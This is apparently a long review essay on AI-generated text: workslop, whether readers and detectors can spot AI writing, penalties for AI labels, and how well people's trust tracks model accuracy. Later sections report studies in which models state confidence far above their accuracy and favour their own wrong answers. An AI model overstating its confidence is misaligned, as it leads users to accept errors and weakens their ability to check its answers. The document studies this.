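The survey is better evidence that people resent workslop than of what it costs. Respondents estimated the time themselves, and they often had to guess whether a document came from AI. Offices had empty memos and slide decks long before ChatGPT, and the survey doesn't show whether there are more of them now. The cost figures also don't subtract the time that senders saved. BetterUp has a commercial interest, since its summary of the survey ends by offering its own platform as the remedy. It also reports the sample size inconsistently, giving it as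 1,004 in *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) still repeated the $9 million estimate in June 2026.

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, cite similar figures from a survey of US desk workers. In that survey, 38% had received workslop, and they spent an estimated 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. The researchers point out that the problem is older than AI, because collaboration software can save one person effort by shifting the work to someone else. They used their own interviews and survey at Microsoft to list what co-workers expect of one another when they prepare and share work done with AI.

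### Does cheap text deserve less attention?

The effort argument combines two claims, and someone can accept either one and reject the other. The first is that a text that took little work gives readers less reason to believe that someone thought it through. The second is that it's unfair for a writer to ask for more of a reader's time than the writer was willing to put in.

Effort was never very strong evidence of quality. People have always been able to work hard on something and get it wrong, and a text that took little effort can still be true. Even in Galdin and Silbert's model of the market before ChatGPT, the correlation between a freelancer's score and their estimated ability was 0.55, so some good proposals came from mediocre freelancers. Good writing can also be quick. Alberto, in *It's AI, so I Didn't Read*, points out that nobody dismisses Dostoevsky for writing some of his best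 stories in an afternoon. Alberto thinks writers owe readers intention but don't have to struggle over the writing.

A writer who uses a model may still have done the thinking. Furze describes authors who start from their own ideas and notes, reject many of the model's suggestions and rewrite the rest. Readers can't see this work. He compares these authors to people in a 1990s experiment who tapped out well-known tunes on a table while hearing the melody in their heads. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the tunes, but listeners recognised only 3 of 120. Careful authors may likewise overestimate how much of their care shows.

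*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria that put a lot of work into AI drafts before clients see them. Workers described guiding a model through several attempts, comparing tools, checking the result and fixing details that didn't fit local conditions. Sometimes a draft needed so much fixing that they gave up on it. They may put in this effort partly because a client can go elsewhere, whereas a colleague who receives workslop usually has to deal with it.

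The old signal could mislead employers about people writing in a second language. Suppose an able engineer in the letter example needs eight hours to write polished English. The letter would cost her $240, so she doesn't send it, and the employer assumes she is less able. A model lets her show what she knows. Judis likes a blog post that calls AI-written posts insulting, but makes an exception for grammar fixes and translation. Vaccari cites a study in which writing assistance that didn't use generative AI increased hiring, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied. Help with wording may therefore do little harm if the applicant still has to supply the content.

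These replies don't settle the question for a reader who knows nothing about the author. If readers can't tell whether a generated text had hours of thought behind it or none, caution is reasonable, even though it is unfair to careful authors. But refusing to read anything that looks like AI is a crude form of caution, partly because readers often misjudge who wrote a text. Alberto demonstrates this by revealing at the end of the essay that AI wrote part of it.

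The fairness claim doesn't depend on accuracy, so proving that a text is correct won't satisfy someone like Larsson. In *I can’t bear to read AI-generated prose*, the Surfing Complexity blogger describes the same feeling and considers it irrational. The blogger reads non-fiction to learn, admits to being a poor judge of which texts are AI-generated, and accepts that in principle it shouldn't matter where the words came from. But the blogger struggles to read a design document that seems AI-written, because it feels like a breach of an "implicit contract".

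The same blogger happily reads a chatbot's answers to their own questions. Those answers took no more effort to write than the design document did, so low effort alone can't explain the reaction. In a chat, the reader chose to ask and knows that nobody has vouched for the answer, whereas a colleague who shares a document is asking for the reader's time and implying that the contents are worth it. Oxide makes a similar distinction. It tells staff never to let a model write their chat messages, emails or review comments, but allows generated text in technical documentation, where readers care about correctness and hardly notice who the author is. A human must still verify the text and take responsibility for it.

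If the breach is asking for attention without earning it, the sender can do something about it. *Generating words?* suggests keeping generated text to a few paragraphs, and raises the possibility that the prompt alone would have been enough. Oxide requires engineers to review AI-generated code themselves before asking a colleague to review it. The same rule would work for a report, since a sender who has read every line has spent at least as much time on it as they are asking the reader to spend.

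How much readers lose also depends on what the writer wants from them. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing to persuade from writing to inform. An applicant competing with 60 others wants to look like a strong candidate whether or not they are one, so applications become less informative when polish takes little effort. But a model that helps an employer explain what a job involves could save everyone time, because the employer wants suitable people to apply.

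## Can readers tell who wrote a text, and what does a label change?

Readers who want to avoid AI text, or read it more warily, have to recognise it first. Most people do little better than guessing, although some frequent users of language models are very good at it. But knowing who wrote a text doesn't tell readers whether to believe it or where its errors are, because both people and models can be right or wrong.

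| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | A retired ship's pilot writes that the canal has no locks | A travel blogger confuses it with Panama and describes its locks |
| A model wrote it | A chatbot writes that ships pass through at sea level | A chatbot writes the Suez paragraph |

A reader who can always tell AI text from human text may still not know whether a particular text is accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that people wrote 50 of 100 texts and models wrote the other 50, and that five of the human texts and 20 of the AI texts contain a serious error. Someone who rejects every AI text and accepts the rest makes the right decision about 65 texts, the 45 sound human ones and the 20 faulty AI ones. Someone who accepts everything is right about 75. Rejecting all AI texts does better than accepting them only if more than half of them contain a serious error. Recognising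 AI text can still help a reader decide which texts to check for errors.

### Readers without much practice

Earlier studies mostly found that readers were guessing about who wrote a text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews several, including a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues that used models older than ChatGPT. In six experiments, people couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an AI system had written a personal self-description. They relied on rules that sound sensible but don't work, such as taking personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. Jakesch and colleagues also showed that AI systems could use these rules to produce text that seemed human.

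Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much either. The same review describes a survey in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction judged who had written research abstracts. Their accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

Most of these studies asked only about authorship. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had people rate news fragments on two scales, one from certainly machine to certainly human and the other from certainly fake to certainly legitimate. Across 2,318 judgments, the 1,054 participants gave human and machine texts almost the same authorship ratings (d = 0.04).

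The design separates the two questions well, but the data are weak. About 98% of the fragments came from models, which would leave only about 46 judgments of human texts, too few to rule out a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. The paper also gives a minimum of five fragments per person, which would require more than twice as many judgments as it reports. Its finding that accuracy falls after about 30 fragments, which Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue, therefore needs confirming.

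The best-known recent test is *Bot or not* by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. It used six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. In two of the experiments, 905 people each read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. About 40% succeeded in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Some news reports, such as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), gave only the lower figure.

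Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the two experiments were about the same size, 40% is too low to be bad luck, so those readers probably noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. They may have assumed that the story they liked more was the human one. In a separate experiment, 1,682 people each read one of the six stories, and they gave the AI stories higher average ratings for quality and engagement. Weisberg says people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing needs human qualities such as lived experience. Someone who assumes this will tend to think a person wrote the better story. But the experiments used only three pairs of stories, so one unusual pair could have changed the result a lot.

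### Readers who use models every day

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, got nearly the opposite result. They hired people to read 300 English non-fiction articles, label each as human or AI-generated, and explain each decision in a paragraph. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Five of the annotators often used language models for writing. Without special training or feedback, they misclassified only one article by majority vote. They did better than most automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI texts or altered them to seem more human.

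A majority vote of five readers is more accurate than the readers are individually. If the five made their mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 93% of the time for the majority to misjudge one article in 300. One such reader alone would misjudge about 21 of the 300, which is still far better than any result in the Villanova experiments.

Practice probably explains much of the gap. In the Villanova experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in AI did better, while expertise in literature made no difference. Loth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between how accurately people identified authorship and how familiar they said they were with fake news. AI expertise and familiarity with fake news were both self-reported, and neither study gave people practice to see whether they improved. But the results suggest that knowing how machine text tends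 to read helps, and novelists and peer reviewers may never have learned this.

The texts differed too. A model's habits have room to recur in an article, but may not in a self-description. Longer texts aren't always easier to identify, though. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, people correctly identified the authorship of questionnaire answers 76% of the time, and their odds of being right fell by 6.1% with each additional word. At that rate, ten more words would cut the odds almost in half. This rate can't hold for whole articles, because the frequent users would then have failed completely. A short survey answer may be easier to recognize as a model's because people seldom write so neatly in surveys, whereas readers expect polish in a magazine story.

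Instructions to a model also affect whether people take it for human. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports on an experiment in which people talked to models and to other people. When the researchers told the models to adopt a specific human personality, judges took some of them for human more than half the time. Fiction, as in the Villanova stories, also gives a model a narrator's voice to imitate.

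Readers without practice often pick the wrong clues. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, which describes a dataset of people's guesses, warns that polish, repetition, detail and punctuation can seem like signs of AI, although human writing has them too. Even "rather than" is a poor clue in a single paper, since more than a third of the language-technology papers from 2019 used it.

### Can anyone still tell in 2026?

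The models Russell and colleagues used are now about two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with models from 2026. The best evidence about current models is indirect, because the readers were other models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Across about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-generated ones, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram.

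AI text can therefore still be distinguished from human text. Claude Opus 5.5 could correctly name the company behind 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, which suggests that each company's models still have a recognisable style. The models that judged the texts also explained their verdicts in plain language, often citing features that earlier research had found in AI writing. A practised reader could probably notice some of these features, but a model may be responding to patterns too slight for anyone to see. Readers may also respond differently to AI and human text without being able to tell them apart. In a study that Prajod and colleagues describe, readers guessed the source at about chance level, but a program could predict it from their eye movements and bodily responses.

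All this applies mainly to models writing in their default style, since Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts from Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

A text's ideas and prose may also come from different sources. A manager might plan a report and have a model write it, or write the report themselves from a model's plan. Desai and colleagues therefore asked about ideas and prose separately. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited a person with the ideas in 99% of documents that combined human ideas with AI prose, but recognised the prose as AI in only 81% of them.

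### The same text under two labels

If readers can't tell who wrote a text, a publisher can label it. Readers often trust or like a text less when a label says that AI was involved, an effect called a disclosure penalty. Researchers measure it by keeping the words the same and changing only what readers believe about the author.

Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines in 2024. According to Prajod and colleagues' summary of the study, people judged labelled headlines less accurate, whether or not they were true, and seemed to assume that a machine had written them entirely. The label couldn't show readers which headlines were false, though a display of the evidence might.

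Labels affect stories too. In the Villanova experiment with 1,682 readers, half believed that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had. Readers gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human-written, whoever had written them, although people with a favourable view of AI rated the stories they thought were AI-generated higher than other readers did. Haoran Chu and a co-author found the same pattern in 2024, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

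Justin Berg of the University of Michigan and co-authors ran the largest set of experiments, 16 with a total of 27,491 people. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the first five, in which people read poems and stories by ChatGPT and some believed a person had written them. The AI label lowered ratings for poetry and prose, for first-person and third-person writing, and for stories about humans, aliens, animals and robots. The researchers then tried to remove the penalty by presenting the AI as more human or describing the work as a collaboration. Nothing reliably worked, and Berg calls the penalty "sticky" in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

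Still, not every study finds a penalty. *Know Your Author* found none. People may also say they like a story less without treating it any differently. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people read the first half of a story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half knew this, and the others believed Brown had written it. Those who knew gave lower ratings but, according to Johnson's account, reposted by WordDisk, were willing to spend as much time and money as the others to finish the story.

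An AI label may not change how readers' eyes move over a text either. Yerushalmi, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Text Origin (AI or Expert) on Credibility and Reading Patterns*, had 12 people in their twenties read two 270-word texts, both written by ChatGPT. One was labeled as AI-written and the other as written by a human expert, and the labels were swapped for half the readers. The average fixation lasted 220 ms under the AI label and 215 ms under the expert label, not a significant difference, and readers went back over the text about equally often. Yet they rated the "expert" text as more credible. With 12 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in eye movements. Part of the credibility gap may also come from the word "expert", since neither text was labeled as written by an ordinary person.

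### Short notices and long ones in Amsterdam

Prajod and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much detail a notice about AI use should give. Participants first read four articles without notices, then eight that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. One group saw a single line above each of the eight, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a notice of about 60 words that described what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors.

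The researchers instructed all 40 participants to read the notice, then excluded six who had missed it or not read it in at least one session. Of the remaining 34, 30 had usable eye-tracking data.

| Average per article | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking, all articles | 53.5 s | 58.7 s | 49.5 s |
| Time spent looking, AI-edited articles | 54.4 s | 60.7 s | 48.0 s |
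| Time spent looking, lifestyle articles | 47.3 s | 57.8 s | 45.8 s |
| Saccades, all articles | 208 | 222 | 187 |
| Reported effort (maximum 30) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.3 |

People who saw the one-line notice looked at the page 19% longer than people who saw the detailed one (d = 0.34), and made more saccades. Both differences were statistically significant, and Prajod and colleagues call this a higher attentional load. Compared with no notice, the one-line notice significantly increased looking time only for lifestyle articles. Pupil size hardly changed, and readers reported about the same effort in all three conditions, so they did not seem to find the extra looking tiring.

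The researchers suggest that readers who see a short notice learn only that AI played some part, and then search the article for signs of it. This fits the larger effect for AI-edited articles, whose one-line notice said only that an AI tool had added "an extra layer" to the editing. But the detailed notice may also have made people read less carefully. It said that a human had checked the article, and people who saw it spent the least time on the page even though the page had more words.

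The result is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Different people saw the short and long notices, so a few slow readers in one group could produce much of the difference. The test values are also about what one would get by counting every article a person read as a separate observation, which would overstate the amount of independent evidence. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so any comparison with those articles includes the effects of practice and fatigue.

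In interviews, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed notice, but six people said that readers would probably skip it, as they skip cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short notice that expands on request. This might satisfy curious readers without burdening the rest, but the researchers didn't test it. They also cite earlier findings that detailed notices can reduce trust more than short ones.

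### Is the penalty a bias?

If readers trust the same text less when it is labeled as AI-written, that doesn't prove they are biased. They don't know that the text is the same under both labels, and someone who can't check a headline has to go by its source. Suppose 90% of a site's human-written headlines are accurate, but only 80% of its AI-written ones are. A reader who learns that AI wrote a headline should then lower their confidence from 90% to 80%, even if that headline is true. To show bias in judgments of accuracy, researchers would have to find that confidence falls by more than the real difference in error rates, and none of these experiments measured that difference.

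Altay and Gilardi's readers mistakenly assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without human help. On that assumption, they would distrust a journalist who had a model tidy a headline as much as a site that publishes whatever a model writes.

The penalty is harder to defend when readers can judge a text without knowing who wrote it, as they can with its style. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, who asked 556 people which of two texts better captured a given style. Swapping the labels changed how people rated the same text, which looks like bias. Language models that did the same task were biased too.

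Even so, beliefs about an author can change what a reader gets out of a text. Haverals and Martin's *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which people read metaphors they thought came from either a famous poet or a computer program. They found the metaphors attributed to the poet more meaningful, read them faster and interpreted them more richly. Readers have less reason to work at a metaphor if nobody meant anything by it, much as Oxide's staff see little point in struggling with a passage that nobody understood.

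Berg and his co-authors' results in *The authenticity penalty* suggest that readers of fiction aren't mainly estimating quality when they penalize a story for an AI label. Telling people that AI was highly capable did not reduce the penalty, which also appeared with award-winning stories by people. A human-AI collaboration lost about as much as a story by AI alone. If readers were judging how much care went into a story, a human co-author should have reduced the penalty.

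The AI label did make the work seem less authentic. Someone who reads fiction partly to hear from another person can reasonably enjoy a story less if they think AI wrote it, but they would be wrong to conclude from the label that the plot is worse. Authenticity hardly matters in a safety manual, so its readers should care about the label only as far as it predicts errors.

### People mistaken for machines

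Readers also penalize people they wrongly suspect of using AI. In the Florida study, stories got lower ratings under an AI label even when a person had written them. Suspicion may have a milder effect than an explicit label, but the consequences for a student or job applicant can be much more serious than a slightly lower rating.

Even skilled readers would accuse many innocent people if few writers used AI. Suppose a teacher is right 93% of the time about both human and AI essays, and AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. The teacher catches 93 of those but accuses 63 of the 900 students who did their own work, so about two in five accusations are false. If AI had written half the essays, 7% of accusations would be false. A teacher who doesn't know how many students use AI therefore can't tell how likely an accusation is to be correct.

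Automatic detectors now wrongly flag human writing as AI far less often than that, at least on familiar kinds of text. When Desai and colleagues ran detectors on 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had classified as human, though nobody knows for certain who wrote those. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that earlier detectors were biased against non-native speakers of English.

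In May 2026, the writer who eventually won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, used Claude to check whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The writer was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early, since models have become good at detecting AI writing. But a model's stated reason for its verdict can be bad. On documents that combined human ideas with AI prose, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the prose 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when its stated reason was that a date in the text showed it was too old to be AI-generated.

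An accuser and the accused may also disagree about what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including a set of texts in which the model typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only when the editing passes a threshold. A student who had a model correct a few verbs could therefore be guilty by the first standard but not the second, even if no one is mistaken about how the essay was written.

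## What it means for trust to match accuracy

Readers have to decide how far to believe a text, whoever wrote it. Researchers study that decision by comparing people's confidence in a set of answers with how many of the answers are right. Someone can do well on one such comparison and badly on another, so it matters which one a study reports.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gets 60% of a reader's questions right, and the reader gives every answer a 60% chance of being right. The reader is perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches the share of right answers, but they can't tell which answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* about a model that reports 60% confidence every time.

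A reader who is 95% confident in every right answer and 85% confident in every wrong one trusts the model far too much. But their discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, is perfect, so they could find every error by checking the answers they were 85% confident in.

The usual measure of calibration sorts N answers into groups by the reader's confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. For each group b, which holds n_b answers, it compares the average confidence with the share of answers that are right:

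calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in b − share right in b|

The reader who says 60% every time scores 0, while the overconfident reader scores 0.6 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.85 − 0|, or 0.37.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (short for "area under the curve"). It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer:

AUC = share of pairs in which the reader is more confident in the right answer

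Guessing scores 0.5. Saying 60% every time also scores 0.5, because a tie counts as half. The overconfident reader scores 1. Papers don't always distinguish the two terms, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean discrimination.

Group averages can also hide poor calibration. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had 502 people predict the results of American football games. On average, they expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6% right. But individual estimates were off by an average of 16 percentage points, and the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. Some of that error is due to chance, since each person predicted only 12 to 16 games.

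### Acting on an answer

People can say how much they trust an answer and then do something that doesn't match, often for good reason. Whether to act on an answer also depends on what is at stake. If acting on a right answer gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L, it pays to act when

confidence > L / (L + G)

If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes 90, the reader should accept only answers they are more than 90% sure of. In a pub quiz where wrong answers aren't penalized, any answer more likely to be right than the reader's own guess is worth writing down. So following an answer doesn't prove that someone trusts it. The rule also shows why discrimination isn't enough, since the reader who gave every wrong answer 85% confidence would accept them all if the stakes required only 80%.

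Accepting an AI answer that is wrong is called overreliance. Researchers can count it as a share of the wrong answers or as a share of the accepted ones:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

False trust depends on how often the model is right as well as on the reader, which makes it easy to misread.

### The same reader with a better model

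In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve. One group saw an argument for each answer, and accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. The table applies those rates to 2,000 answers from a model that is right half the time, as in the study, and to 2,000 from a model that is right 95% of the time.

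| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 750 | 1,425 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 580 | 58 |
| Right answers rejected | 250 | 475 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 420 | 42 |
| Overreliance rate | 58% | 58% |
| False trust | 44% | 4% |

In general, if the model is right with probability a, and the reader accepts a share h of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones,

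false trust = (1 − a)f / (ah + (1 − a)f)

The fall from 44% to 4% comes entirely from the model making fewer errors, because the reader misses 58 of every 100 errors in both cases. Accepting everything unread would give false trust of 50% with the first model and 5% with the second, so the reader's judgment lowers it by only six points and one point, respectively.

False trust can stay low even if the reader gets much worse at catching errors. Suppose that after months with the better model, they accept 95% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones. They now catch seven errors in 100 instead of 42, but false trust rises only from 3.9% to 4.9%. Palod and colleagues made half the answers in their study wrong because, with a nearly perfect model, every kind of explanation would seem to work well, whether or not anyone was evaluating the answers.

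Suspicion is also less useful when errors are rare. With the better model, 475 of the 517 answers that the reader rejects are right. If rejecting an answer means doing without it, the reader would be better off accepting everything. If it means looking the answer up, they find one error in about every 12 checks, compared with one in 20 if they checked at random. A reader whose doubts are nearly always unfounded may reasonably stop checking, and then they miss the errors that remain.

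A better model may not reduce the number of false things a reader believes. If the reader accepts a tenth as many wrong answers per question but asks ten times as many questions, they end up believing just as many false things. They may also start to use the model for decisions where a mistake would do more harm.

### What a model's probabilities show and its text doesn't

A model's internal probabilities contain some information about which of its answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches readers. In the study, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words.

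For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers scaled the model's probabilities for the letters A to D to add up to 100% and used the probability of the letter it chose as its confidence. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

Participants never saw these figures. They read 40 questions each, along with the model's answers and ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. About 40 people did this for each model. The "matched wording" columns come from a later experiment.

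| Model | Calibration error: model | Readers | Readers, matched wording | AUC: model | Readers | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, readers were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time. The models' probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The reader in the worked example, who can only accept or reject, has an AUC of (1 + 0.75 − 0.58) / 2, or 0.585, which is close to the result for real readers here. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at judging the model's answers about it.

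The gap in calibration is less consistent. It was large for the multiple-choice questions, where people overestimated the models, but small for GPT-4o mini. The choice of questions may also have enlarged it. To cover every level of model confidence, the researchers included far more doubtful answers than a user would normally get. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. Participants couldn't have known this, so some of their overconfidence may have been a fair estimate of how the model usually performs. The choice of questions doesn't explain the gap in discrimination, because readers and models faced the same ones.

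### Longer explanations and matched wording

Steyvers and colleagues then showed 179 other people explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones were typically 24 to 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at judging whether the answer was correct. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could be due to chance. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar pattern when 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

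Wording also had a strong effect. People were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident after "somewhat sure", and most confident after "sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the phrase to that confidence, they kept only the ratings where the two agreed. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" matched anything above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" matched anything above 75%. In these ratings, readers' discrimination and calibration both improved for all three models, as the table shows.

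The improvement is therefore simulated, and no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, which inflates the gain. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUC was 0.649, still above the original 0.589. A further experiment with 81 people, which reworded the explanations differently, found similar gains. The effect could be larger in practice if people learned over time that the wording reflected the model's confidence.

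Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' ratings but not their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also picked an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one, because they had only their own knowledge to rely on. Someone who can look things up would gain more from knowing which answers to check.

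Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound more confident than the probabilities the models assign to their answers warrant. Preference training may favour detailed, convincing explanations because people like them. Or, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a result that fits the second explanation. Models gave some wrong answers almost no chance of being right when the user had proposed them, but up to a 60% chance when the same answers appeared as the model's own.

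### Would newer models give the same result?

The models in this experiment are old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer test is *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), in which 210 people read messages from a partner in a puzzle game and judged whether it had placed a piece correctly. With generic messages, people gave the moves an average score of 77.6 out of 100 for correctness, although only 36% were right. Their average scores for right and wrong moves differed by only 0.1 points. With messages that hedged, the average score fell to 56.1, and right moves scored 27.7 points higher than wrong ones.

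That agrees with the earlier result that default wording gave readers almost no information about which answers were right, while suitable hedging gave them some. But hedges help only if they appear in the right places. In a small extra group with "self-hedged" messages, apparently ones where the model chose its own hedges, the difference was only 8.8 points.

People can be almost as confident in their own decisions when AI advice is wrong as when it is right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who received AI advice without an explanation rated their confidence at 5.86 out of 7 when the advice was right and 5.70 when it was wrong.

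### What people take "likely" to mean

Matching a model's wording to its confidence works only if readers understand the words in roughly the same way. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined earlier studies into a table of the probabilities people attach to 115 expressions. On average, people read "likely" as about 70% and "very likely" as about 85%.

People interpret expressions of confidence very differently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, and they read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people also differ a good deal over what "very confident" means. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied heavily on models' expressions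 of confidence in every language tested, but the degree varied by language.

On average, readers don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark based on 20 studies of human readers, in which the average readings of the two words add up to 85% rather than 100%. A reader who applies these averages literally should therefore be 15 percentage points more confident in an answer that is "unlikely to be wrong" than in one that is "likely to be right".

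Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 such expressions, and the models ranked them in the same order as people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. But a model can interpret "likely" as people do and still attach it to the wrong answers. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to express uncertainty in words when answering questions, then converted those words to numbers using the human table. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school maths problems, where they did worse than chance.

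### When a model says it is 90% sure

Asking a model for a percentage avoids the ambiguity of words, but the percentage is often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and reports an average stated confidence of 88%, though only 79% of answers were right. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was under 10%.

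More recent models differ from one another so much that an average says little. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among the four options and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103 each, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score doesn't by itself show which of the two was poor.

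In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models on questions about invented financial documents. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, so these figures would barely help a reader decide which answers to check. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 83% of the time. With the same documents, Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. When it stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. It became slightly overconfident when irrelevant documents were mixed in.

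These results rest on only 41 questions, each asked three times, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. Under the original grading, 72% of the wrong answers across all six models tested with the mixed documents had a confidence of 80% or more. A provisional regrading reduced that share to about half.

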